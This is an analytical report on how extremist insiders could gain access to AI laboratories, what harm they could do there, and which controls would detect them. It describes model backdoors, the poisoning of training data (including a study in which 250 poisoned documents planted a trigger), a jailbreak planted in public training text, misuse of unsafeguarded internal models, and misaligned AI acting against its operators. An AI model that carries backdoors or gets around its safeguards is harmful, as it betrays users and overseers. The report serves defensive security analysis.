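# Extremist insiders at AI laboratories: how they could gain access and which controls would detect or stop them

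## What is an insider threat, and why does it matter at an AI laboratory?

An insider threat is the danger that someone an organisation has trusted with access will use it to do harm. Spies, embezzlers and saboteurs are familiar examples, and governments, banks and nuclear operators have worked on the problem for decades. It now also concerns frontier laboratories, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models are valuable trade secrets, but the harm from an insider may extend beyond the companies' own business. The American policy research organisation RAND (2024) gave national security and public safety as reasons to protect such models from theft.

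An employee who sells a trade secret to a competitor costs the company money, but one who believes in mass violence could use the same access to harm people who have never dealt with the company.

### What the terms mean

British officials have used the word "insider" in two ways, which makes older and newer guidance easy to misread. *Insider Threat in a Pandemic* (2021), from the government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), defines an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), dropped that definition in May 2023 and now counts as an insider any person who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. Nearly all insiders in this sense are harmless. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity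 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses almost the same wording as NPSA. In CREST's *Ten Top Tips on Insider Risk*, Paul Martin, a former head of CPNI, accepts both meanings but asks people to state which one they intend.

The broad meaning suits a laboratory better, because nobody can know in advance which people with access will turn out to be dangerous. In that sense, an insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's people, premises, systems or information, including contractors. An infiltrator is an insider who joined intending to do harm. An extremist is a person who supports violence or mass harm for an ideological, religious or political cause. This definition excludes people who think AI companies are reckless and protest lawfully outside their offices or campaign for a law to stop them, as well as employees who privately agree with them.

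The standard definitions of insider threat only partly fit extremists at AI laboratories. CISA's general definition covers harm to the organisation, and its entry on terrorism covers violence against the organisation by members or close associates. An extremist at an AI laboratory might have no quarrel with the employer, and might use its model against others while leaving its property and staff unharmed. A definition from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that advises states on nuclear security, fits better. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* defines an insider as someone with authorised access who could commit or facilitate unauthorised acts involving nuclear material or facilities, whoever the victim might be.

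More recently, Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, and some security practitioners since have also applied "insider risk" to misaligned AI systems, which act against the intentions of the organisations running them. This report sets that usage aside because the behaviour of AI systems is a separate question from what a human employee might do.

### What a laboratory holds, and who can reach it

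The most closely studied asset is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Whoever holds a copy can run the model and alter it. RAND concentrated on weights because they carry the whole value of an expensive process in one file or set of files. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model, by contrast, cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. A thief skips the first bill and pays only the second. The thief also escapes the company's monitoring and many of its safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and account checks that limit harmful use. (Refusal training sits in the weights themselves, but whoever holds the weights can retrain them.)

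Training code and research methods are harder to protect than the weights. A model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins, is a small piece of information, and RAND points out that it can leave a building "in the mind of an engineer". Many people also need to know it, from the researchers who improve the model to the engineers who make it run efficiently. But this knowledge is probably less useful to an extremist than the weights, because turning it into a frontier model would still take computing power, data and money. A rival company or a state might have these, but a small violent group almost certainly would not.

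Staff can also use or change models in development before public release, sometimes before the safeguards are complete. An employee who can already query such a model doesn't need to steal it. RAND, however, looked only at the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It left out the corruption of training data and the misuse of legitimate interfaces, though it acknowledged that both deserve attention. Much of the best published work on laboratory security therefore deals with a narrower danger than the one an extremist employee would pose.

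How many people can reach these things depends on where the model is. RAND identified five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the company's internal use, the public service, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. Each has its own engineers and operators. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the drawbacks.

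Insiders include people who are not employees. CISA counts contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff, and the IAEA adds first responders and government inspectors. At a laboratory the equivalents would include the cloud provider's data-centre staff, hardware and software suppliers, and outside testers with early access to a model. Martin and Mercer also point to the people who carry out fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. They write that many of them are poorly paid gig workers whose ethical values are largely unknown. Rating a model's answers gives someone much less access than holding its weights, but it still influences the product, and a company may know far less about the raters than about its salaried researchers.

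### Four ways an insider becomes harmful

CPNI's guidance to employers lists several kinds of insider. Some join an organisation to harm it, while others turn against it, or towards a violent cause, after joining. Some act because an outsider has recruited or coerced them, and some do an outsider's work without realising it. The list also includes former staff who act after leaving.

Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became active only after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Security specialists still take infiltration seriously, and RAND includes "candidate placement", the planting of a job applicant, among 38 methods that an attacker might use to get at model weights. Martin and Mercer's finding covers insiders of every sort, and according to CPNI the most common primary motive among them is money. The proportion who join with intent could be different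 among extremists, because a committed ideologue might plan a career around the crime in a way that someone who drifts from debt into fraud does not.

Radicalisation during employment is harder to guard against at hiring because there is nothing yet to find, and even an accurate background check can be out of date three years later. NPSA's *Understanding insider threats* (2015) describes employees who had no malicious intent when they joined but whose loyalties changed afterwards. It lists ideology among the possible motives, along with financial gain, revenge or notoriety, and fear or coercion. Martin argues in the CREST piece that the popular image of the "rotten apple" misleads employers here because it treats danger as a fixed property of a few individuals. In Martin's account, danger arises when a person's character combines with outside pressures, a triggering event and an opportunity.

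An outsider may recruit or coerce an employee through money, appeals to a shared cause, or blackmail, and the employee need not share the outsider's beliefs. The IAEA distinguishes passive insiders, who only supply information, from active ones, who take part and in some cases will use force. Outside involvement is fairly common. Of the roughly 1,100 insiders counted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017), outsiders had recruited or induced 157 (14.0%), and 238 (21.3%) had colluded with at least one outsider. Martin and Mercer consider insiders with a capable outside sponsor the most dangerous, but they have a hostile state in mind, and few extremist groups have comparable resources.

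Unwitting insiders have no harmful intent. The IAEA gives the example of an employee who clicks a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source, giving an adversary information or access. If an extremist outside the laboratory deceived a loyal employee this way, investigating the employee's beliefs would not help, but the laboratory could still protect itself by limiting what each account can do, whatever the account holder's intentions.

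Insiders do not always stay on one route. Someone who radicalises at work may go looking for a group to serve, and someone who passed on a document that seemed harmless may later face blackmail over it. Martin and Mercer therefore describe insiders on several scales instead of sorting them into types. The scales are how deliberate the act is, how far an outsider directs it, how well the insider hides it, when the inclination arose, and how much access the person has.

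### Why an insider is harder to stop than a hacker

The IAEA divides an insider's advantages into access, authority and knowledge. Access is permission to enter the places and systems the job requires, in person or remotely. Authority is the power to carry out operations as part of the job and, for some insiders, to direct other people. Knowledge covers how the site and its systems work, including the measures that protect them. Any one of these may be enough. The agency's example is a headquarters manager who has little access to a nuclear site but could issue a counterfeit delivery order for material stored there.

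An outside hacker has to obtain what an insider already has. Many of the methods in RAND's list, such as stealing passwords, exploiting software flaws or getting past a guarded door, are ways of doing this, and each attempt gives the defender a chance to detect it. Insiders can also choose the weakest target and the best moment, as the IAEA warns, and can spread an act over a long period. At a laboratory, a malicious researcher who opens a sensitive system during working hours looks like any other researcher at work. Mika Aalto, who runs the security training company Hoxhunt, told the trade publication SecureWorld that insider threats are "needles in boxes of needles", since everyone under observation is an authorised user (*Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, 2026).

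The defender also has some advantages. The company knows an insider's name, address and work history, which it seldom knows about a hacker. Frontier model weights take up terabytes, and RAND expects that size to make unauthorised copying easier to spot or prevent. Fear of exposure also restrains many insiders. The IAEA judges that passive insiders, and active ones who avoid violence, would probably stop if they faced a high chance of being identified. This fear has less effect on people who expect to be caught and do not mind, including some violent extremists.

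It is uncertain how often insiders do serious harm, because the successful ones stay hidden. Martin argues that the number of known cases in an organisation mainly measures its ability to detect them, and that finding none is no evidence that the risk is absent. This is a fair warning against complacency, but it cannot show that the risk is large, since the same argument would apply to an organisation with no harmful insiders. RAND's interviews provide somewhat better evidence. The experts disagreed about much else, but they agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and that laboratories should put real effort into reducing it. However, only two of the 32 experts specialised in insider threats.

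### How organisations defend themselves

Managing the risk from human insiders is usually called personnel security. Martin and Mercer divide it into pre-trust measures, in-trust measures and foundations. Pre-trust measures come before an organisation decides to trust someone. They consist mainly of vetting, which checks identity, criminal record, education and work history, and sometimes debts, psychological vulnerabilities or associations with hostile groups. In-trust measures apply once the person has access. They include confidential channels for colleagues to raise concerns, software that flags unusual behaviour on the company's systems, and continuing support for staff, which practitioners call aftercare. Foundations are the governance and culture on which the other measures depend.

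Hiring checks alone cannot cover all four routes. Pre-trust measures might catch an infiltrator or reveal a weakness that someone could later exploit, but they come too early for an employee whose loyalties change in the third year. The model also has no separate stage for the end of trust, although former staff keep what they have learned. The IAEA does treat termination as a separate stage, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the US agency added material on departures that go badly when it revised its main guide in September 2026.

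The evidence on insider threats is thinner than official guidance might suggest. Martin and Mercer, one of whom spent years running personnel security programmes, concede that many established practices in the field have limited empirical support and that practitioners still struggle to find valid predictors of who will become harmful. They expect no single process or technology to be enough.

The common yardstick for technical defences is RAND's set of five security levels, which grade how well a system protects model weights from theft. SL1 should stop amateurs; SL2, most opportunistic attacks by professionals; SL3, criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations and insiders; SL4, most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups; and SL5, most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system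 but leaves them out of that level's threat model. SL3, which has tighter rules on staff and access, is therefore the first level meant to stop a laboratory's own employees.

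## Which extremists might want to get inside an AI laboratory, and has any tried?

RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) lists both well-resourced terrorist organisations and a laboratory's own employees as potential attackers. As of December 2026, no extremist is publicly known to have taken a job at a frontier laboratory in order to do harm. The closest known case is a man who applied to Anthropic under a false name and allegedly threatened its employees' children. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a laboratory that caught an infiltrator would have commercial and legal reasons not to disclose it.

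Extremists might want to get inside an AI laboratory because they want to stop AI and see the laboratory as an enemy, or because they want a weapon and think the laboratory could supply one.

### Extremists who want to stop AI

*A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) describes anti-technology extremism as a flexible set of ideas whose final goal is to eradicate technology. Its adherents see technology as a single self-sustaining machine in which human beings have become cogs. They include insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and, on the far right, eco-fascists. They are angry at AI partly because it has become a symbol of the whole system. The ideas are much older than AI, and their best-known follower is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a former mathematics professor who killed three people and injured 23 in a campaign from 1978 to 1996.

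These extremists attack people who represent technology, such as executives and researchers, and the infrastructure that technology depends on. A job at a laboratory would bring an infiltrator close to both, but the movement's record suggests that its members rarely feel the need for one. Lubrano's *War Against Technology* (2026) lists arson, parcel bombs and the sabotage of cables and pylons, nearly all of it by outsiders. One German anarchist network, the Vulkangruppe, has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011. It claimed responsibility for an attack on power cables in Berlin at the start of 2026 that cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses, citing AI data centres among its reasons. Such an attack requires no knowledge of machine learning. An infiltrator would also have to spend months or years helping to build the technology that the movement wants to destroy.

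Some people who turn to violence against AI belong to no such movement. Lubrano puts the man accused of attacking the home of OpenAI's chief executive in this category, and he reportedly carried a manifesto about AI's existential dangers. Such people are a harder case for a laboratory because the fear that AI could cause human extinction is common in the industry, and senior people at the laboratories have voiced it publicly. Someone with that fear may have the training a laboratory hires for, or may already work there. An employee could come to believe that the company is about to cause a catastrophe and that no regulator will act in time. So far, the employees known to have lost faith in their laboratories have resigned or spoken out, and there is no public case of one turning to violence.

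### Groups that want mass death

A few groups and individuals want to kill as many people as possible, because they expect the world to end or think it should. The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that recruited scientists and released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A group like this would have the strongest motive to seek an unreleased model, since it would want help with chemistry or biology that safeguards block in public models.

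Such groups are rare, however. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that most terrorist organisations have shown limited interest in mass-casualty biological attacks. It also lists obstacles that a better model would not remove, including the need for hands-on laboratory skill, equipment and materials. More recent extremists who welcome mass death seem to have used tools that were already available. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, mention reports that efilists have used AI chatbots to plan attacks. Efilists believe that life brings so much suffering that it ought to end, and only a violent fringe acts on this belief.

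These people are hard to separate from anti-technology extremists. Lubrano points out that many anti-technology narratives rest on apocalyptic expectations. A person who thinks civilisation must collapse may not care much how many die in the process.

### Jihadists and neo-Nazis

Broekaert and Clarke explain that jihadists treat technology as a morally neutral tool, whoever made it, so a follower of the Islamic State can use an American chatbot with a clear conscience. In June 2025 the group's Afghan branch, Islamic State Khorasan Province, went further and described AI in its magazine as a personal religious duty. It soon retracted that phrase, reportedly after other jihadists mocked it, but left the rest of the article in place. The advice was amateurish. The magazine compared the privacy of chatbots and suggested using them for ideas such as a modest-fashion business. Nothing in it suggests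 that the writer had any connection to a frontier laboratory.

By contrast, violent racists, including neo-Nazis, distrust technology companies and prefer to develop their own methods, according to research that Broekaert and Clarke cite. This may make them less likely to seek a job at such a company. But an employee could still adopt such views after being hired, and neo-Nazis have also reportedly used chatbots when planning attacks, despite this distrust.

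It is harder to say how much technical talent these groups could recruit. In *Engineers of Jihad*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found that engineers are far more common among university-educated violent Islamists than chance would predict. CSIS says that terrorists are not usually elite scientists or engineers. Both can be right, because a degree in civil or electrical engineering falls far short of the research record needed to get hired to train frontier models. It might be enough for a job with a supplier, a contractor or a data-centre operator, and people in those jobs are insiders too.

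A group that does have skilled people may not want to spare them. The quality of the Islamic State's vehicle bombs declined towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, which Broekaert and Clarke attribute mainly to the deaths of its engineers. Placing a surviving engineer in an office abroad for several years would have deprived the group of scarce skills, with no guarantee of success. It would also take patience and organisation, which the movement now seems to lack. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) consider the movement fractured and incapable of another operation as sophisticated as the attacks of September 11, 2001.

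### Attacks and threats so far

The known violence against AI companies and their projects has come from outsiders. In the most serious case against a laboratory, on 10 April 2026, a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman was unhurt. Police arrested the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a few hours later as he allegedly tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Officers found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI executives and investors, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a July Wall Street Journal report (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). Prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty.

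Four days before that attack, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis city-county councillor who had supported a data centre. Investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers". The courts had not decided either case when the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* described them. The organisation cautioned that two incidents do not make a unified movement.

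On 15 April a man entered Anthropic's lobby by walking in close behind an employee who had swiped a badge. He told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. By that account he was delivering a warning and should not be counted as an attacker, but his entry shows that a person can get into a laboratory's building without being hired.

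The case closest to infiltration came in the same month. Ellis and colleagues report on a man who had used a false name to apply for a job at Anthropic. In a post, he allegedly threatened to skin employees' children and called this "punishment", because he believed the company had stolen something. The Journal's account mentions no charge or arrest. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't establish that he wanted the job to do harm. People give false names to employers for many reasons, and the grievance as reported sounds more personal than ideological. The case does show that someone hostile enough to make such a threat might also apply for a job, so recruiters and the security team need a way to compare what they know.

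Other threats have had less serious consequences. San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. In December 2026, Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* described a man in South Korea who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with the company's chatbot. Anthropic gave his messages and user data to the FBI, and South Korean police visited him and found no dangerous materials.

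Police in Rome arrested a 26-year-old on 3 April 2026 on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski. The allegations include that he ran an Instagram account promoting violence to more than 200,000 followers. Anarchists set fire to the construction site of an AI campus near Paris in November 2025, and cells in France and Italy claimed attacks on electrical facilities and a university building site in April 2026. Much of what is known about who carried out these attacks comes from the cells' own statements rather than from convictions.

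Nobody has a reliable count of anti-AI violence. Lubrano says that no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists, and that existing databases classify many such attacks as left-wing, right-wing or environmental extremism. Even Kaczynski is often classified as an environmentalist. Any count therefore depends heavily on which attacks the researcher decides to include.

### Why infiltrate a laboratory when the tools are already public?

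The main argument against expecting infiltration is that most terrorists do not need it. CSIS predicts from their past behaviour that they will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms. Terrorist groups prefer methods that already work, because a failed experiment can expose a network or waste scarce money. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. When these groups do adopt a new technology, it is usually one that ordinary people or armies already use.

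On 26 May 2026, anyone could download 368,944 text-generation models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Many are less capable than the best commercial systems, but Broekaert and Clarke argue that this matters little to terrorists, whose tasks are often simple. They found supporters of the Islamic State already discussing models that run on a user's own computer. Extremists have also found commercial chatbots somewhat useful. Two news reports warned about these chatbots in September and October 2026. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism. Zimmermann (2026), in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*, covered Anthropic's concerns about this much graver misuse.

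Several recent cases fit the prediction, and none required an accomplice at a laboratory. In April 2025 Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old supporter of the Islamic State in Vienna and found ChatGPT logs containing violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but no imminent plot. Indian investigators reportedly say in a charge sheet that the main accused in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosives. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram uses AI in its combat and daily operations.

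Infiltration is also less attractive because it could take an applicant many months to get hired, earn trust and reach a useful model. CSIS thinks the newest downloadable models are probably not far behind those of the large companies, so by then the infiltrator's associates might be able to download something comparable for free.

This is a good argument about groups that want help with propaganda, fraud or a conventional attack. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed terrorist attacks, and a public chatbot may help with both. The argument is weaker for a group seeking a biological or chemical weapon, because an unreleased model might provide the very knowledge that public models' safeguards block and downloadable models lack. Such a group might place a high value on a lead of several months. If public safeguards improve and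 downloadable models stay behind in these fields, access to an unprotected model will become more valuable.

The argument that getting inside a laboratory takes too much time and effort to be worthwhile hardly applies to extremists who want to stop AI. They do not want the product, and no downloadable model would help them halt a laboratory's work or reach its staff. The argument also fails for employees who radicalise after joining, because they have already made that effort for other reasons.

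### Whether the violence will grow

Lubrano expects escalation, with steady sabotage and occasional attacks on prominent people. This forecast rests largely on the attackers' own reasoning. Violence against individuals is meant to set an example for others to copy. Moreno-Gama had earlier posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", according to The Week's *AI*, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. After the attack on Altman's home, some people online wrote that it should happen every night. Attacks on infrastructure are meant to hasten the collapse of technological civilisation, so the attackers have no obvious reason to stop. Lubrano adds that people often struggle to tell who is responsible for harm done through an AI system, which can turn public anger on visible people and buildings.

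Lundberg, in *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern*, sees local violence around specific projects as the immediate risk. In the longer term, Lundberg sees a danger that a scattered grievance will gain an organisation and a cause. McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, compares the record of anti-AI violence with how earlier terrorist causes emerged.

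Some evidence suggests that attacks are escalating, but it is thin. Several incidents happened within a few days of one another in April 2026, and a cluster that small could be partly chance or imitation. Even if firebombings became more common, infiltration might not. The attackers have mostly acted alone or in small cells, with simple means, and deceiving a company for a long time requires a very different temperament. The risk of infiltration would rise more if extremists became better organised than if they became more numerous, because a group can support a member through years of waiting and tell that member what to look for.

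### When the label takes in lawful critics

American officials have begun to treat "anti-tech extremism" as a distinct threat. WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* (May 2026) drew on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers, where state and federal agencies share intelligence. WIRED described the category as worryingly broad and read the documents as showing a national shift towards surveillance of people placed in it. It linked this shift to a presidential memorandum that, by its account, directs the Justice Department against people with "anti-American," "anti-Christian" and "anti-capitalism" beliefs. The OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classed the story as a hazard because it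 concerned possible future violence rather than actual harm.

Lubrano takes the threat seriously but, like others, objects to using the label broadly. Most critics of AI worry about jobs, the environment, privacy or loss of control, and pursue those concerns lawfully. Some radicals want to dismantle the entire technological system but reject violence. Treating all of them as a security problem would support the extremists' story about surveillance and oppression, and could push some people towards violence. The Soufan Center (2026), a research organisation that studies extremism, reports that many AI-sceptic groups have distanced themselves from violence as a means of protest.

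Lubrano also thinks it is a mistake to treat the threat as left-wing, as current American counter-terrorism strategy tends to do. Left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 36 per cent of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2025, according to Europol, but most targeted property and few caused casualties. A strategy focused only on the left would miss eco-fascists and people who belong to no movement.

Companies can make the same mistake. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports on one laboratory's plans to monitor its opponents. A company that has received death threats has good reason to watch for more, but a system that tracks activism in general will mostly collect the opinions of people who pose no danger. The problem would be worse inside a laboratory, where an insider-risk programme that treated fear of AI as a warning sign would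 flag many safety researchers, some of whom took the job because of that fear. It would also give employees a reason to hide their doubts, making it harder for managers to notice when one of them had begun to think about violence.

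## What harm could an extremist employee do with access to models in development?

A job at a laboratory helps an extremist mainly if the laboratory's internal models can do things that public ones cannot or will not do, and they often can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) explains that companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. OpenAI used GPT-4 this way for roughly six months. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. The wait can be shorter (outside testers had GPT-5 for only three weeks before its release), but some models may never be released.

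Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. Safety testing is one reason these versions exist. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen learns nothing from a refusal, so Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much it helped people with virology. The people with access to the most permissive version of a dangerous model therefore include safety testers.

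An extremist employee with access to models in development could misuse a model, copy its weights, take the research methods behind it, or tamper with it so that it harms people later.

### What the safeguards change

Anthropic's 2026 releases show how much a public model's behaviour depends on the safeguards around it. In June the company launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that both use the same underlying model. Fable passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which cannot reason well enough to complete the dangerous ones. For Mythos, Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company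 kept this arrangement when it upgraded both models in November, and organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

TechSpot's report on the earlier preview gives some idea of what the less restricted model can do. About 150 organisations received the preview from April onwards, and its users reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. They wanted to fix the flaws, but an attacker could use the same skill to break in. The total is weak evidence of what one employee could achieve, because it combines the work of many teams examining systems that they owned and understood.

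When a Fable customer asks for help with an attack, the request is rerouted to a weaker model, so the customer gets that model's answer at best. An employee who can query Fable without the rerouting gets the stronger model's answer. Anthropic screens outside organisations through its verification programmes before giving them similar access. The equivalent checks on employees are the hiring process and the laboratory's internal access rules.

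### Using an internal model without public safeguards

This harm requires only an account that can query the model. The employee doesn't have to steal or alter anything, and may use the same account for ordinary work all day.

How much an extremist would gain from access to a model in development depends on the kind of attack. For biological weapons, the evidence is worrying but indirect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. That falls well short of showing that the models would help. An employee using a model without safeguards would still face the practical obstacles that CSIS lists.

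Those obstacles matter much less in hacking, where the model's output can itself be the weapon. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. Anthropic initially did not release it to the general public because it feared the model would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. An extremist who wanted to disrupt a hospital network or a power company might therefore get more help from an internal model than one who wanted to make a biological virus.

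Delaney and colleagues argue that laboratories should measure this advantage directly, by comparing the help an internal model gives with what people can get from public models and other sources. If the difference is negligible, an employee's access adds negligible danger. The answer changes with each generation of models, so a reassuring result for last year's model may not apply to this year's.

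An internal model may still refuse clearly harmful requests, even from authorised staff, unless the employee has a helpful-only version. Those who review the laboratory's records of what staff ask its models are best placed to notice misuse. They need to know what work each person has been assigned, because a question about enhancing a pathogen would look odd from someone in the accounts department but routine from a biosecurity tester. A laboratory that keeps no such records, or never reviews them, would probably learn of the misuse only from its consequences.

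### Copying the weights

When an employee misuses a model on the company's own systems, the company's logs record the activity and it can revoke access at any moment. An employee who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the company's logging, safeguards or ability to cut off access.

Copying a model requires access to its files, which is a different permission from querying it or fine-tuning it through an interface. Delaney and colleagues include the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. A laboratory may guard its newest model closely and forget that last year's would still be valuable to a violent group.

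A small group would still need specialised servers to run the stolen model. It would have to buy or rent them, and cloud providers keep records of their customers. The thief could avoid this problem by publishing the weights for anyone to use. That might appeal to someone who wants as much destruction as possible, but it makes less sense for an anti-technology extremist, who would be spreading the technology they want to destroy.

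The security team has the best chance of noticing, since the files are huge and few jobs require anyone to move them. But a laboratory cannot count on catching every thief. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had made so far. Delaney and colleagues say such defences would have to withstand, for example, insiders working with a state's intelligence service. Few extremists have such a sponsor, so the admission is less alarming here than it would be in a report on espionage.

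### Taking research methods

Research methods are the techniques and design choices that make one laboratory's models better than another's. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to RAND's earlier work on model weights, describes how these methods are scattered across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. Someone can pass on some methods in a few lines of code or a short conversation, or learn them from a glance at a colleague's screen. It identifies 44 ways an attacker might obtain them.

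This is the hardest of the four harms to notice. A researcher who learns a method at work and remembers it has broken no rule and left no unusual trace. The first sign may be a rival's sudden improvement, but even that could be innocent, because researchers at different companies often arrive at similar ideas. The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which limits how much any one person can learn.

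Methods are also the least useful of the four to most extremists, who lack the computing power to apply them. An extremist could still pass them to a state or company that has enough computing power, perhaps in return for money or protection. Some methods might also help a group get more out of a model it has already downloaded. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that disclosure could in some cases lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities, but they leave each organisation to decide which of its methods deserve protection.

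### Tampering with a model

An extremist employee could harm people who trust a model by tampering with it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides tampering into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it act in the attacker's interests.

Sabotage would be the natural choice for an employee who wants to stop AI, but it is the easier of the two to catch. Developers constantly test their models' abilities, and during training they save copies and record the error rate at each point, so sudden damage stands out. An employee could also slow the work by introducing bugs into the training software, which Banerjee and Aarne consider quite plausible but do not analyse. Either act could waste a great deal of money and computing time, but seems unlikely to halt a company for long.

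Subversion can be much less obvious. In its crudest form, it gives a model a consistent political slant, which testers can find by repeatedly asking about sensitive subjects. A backdoor is harder to find because it is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because the testers never use the trigger.

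The access an attacker needs depends on which stage of a model's development they want to corrupt. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, uses vast amounts of text from the public internet, so an attacker does not have to work for the company to tamper with it. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. But an outsider cannot control whether the planted text gets through the company's filters. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, relies mostly on private data, and corrupting that data usually requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check this data less carefully, because they expect attacks to come from the internet and may underestimate the threat from their own staff.

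Changing a model's instructions is even simpler. Many chatbots have a system prompt, a text that the company places before every conversation. Anyone with permission to edit it can change the product's behaviour within minutes, though colleagues can read the new text and restore the old one. Insiders have interfered with model training at ByteDance and with a chatbot's instructions at xAI.

### How little corrupted data a backdoor may need

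In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest experiment up to then to test whether an attacker has to control some percentage of a model's training data. Researchers used to assume so, which made large models look fairly safe, since even 0.1% of their data is an enormous quantity of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the training data to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and behave normally the rest of the time. In the main comparison, larger models received proportionally more clean text, so the largest was trained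 on over 20 times as much as the smallest. If the effect depended on the percentage of corrupted documents, the same number of them should have affected the larger models far less.

The same number of documents had about the same effect on models of every size. One hundred were too few to create a reliable backdoor, but 250 were enough, even in the largest models, where they made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The team measured success by how much more unpredictable a model's output became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale made the text noticeably worse, and 250 documents produced an increase of more than 200 at every model size.

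The study mainly tested a backdoor that makes models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance at worst. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training. Frontier models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters. In its account of the study, Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier work found it harder to corrupt a model's code or bypass its safeguards than to make it produce nonsense. The researchers also did not test whether their backdoors would survive a commercial model's safety training. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Banerjee and Aarne therefore go beyond the evidence when they suggest that a small number of documents can poison models of any size.

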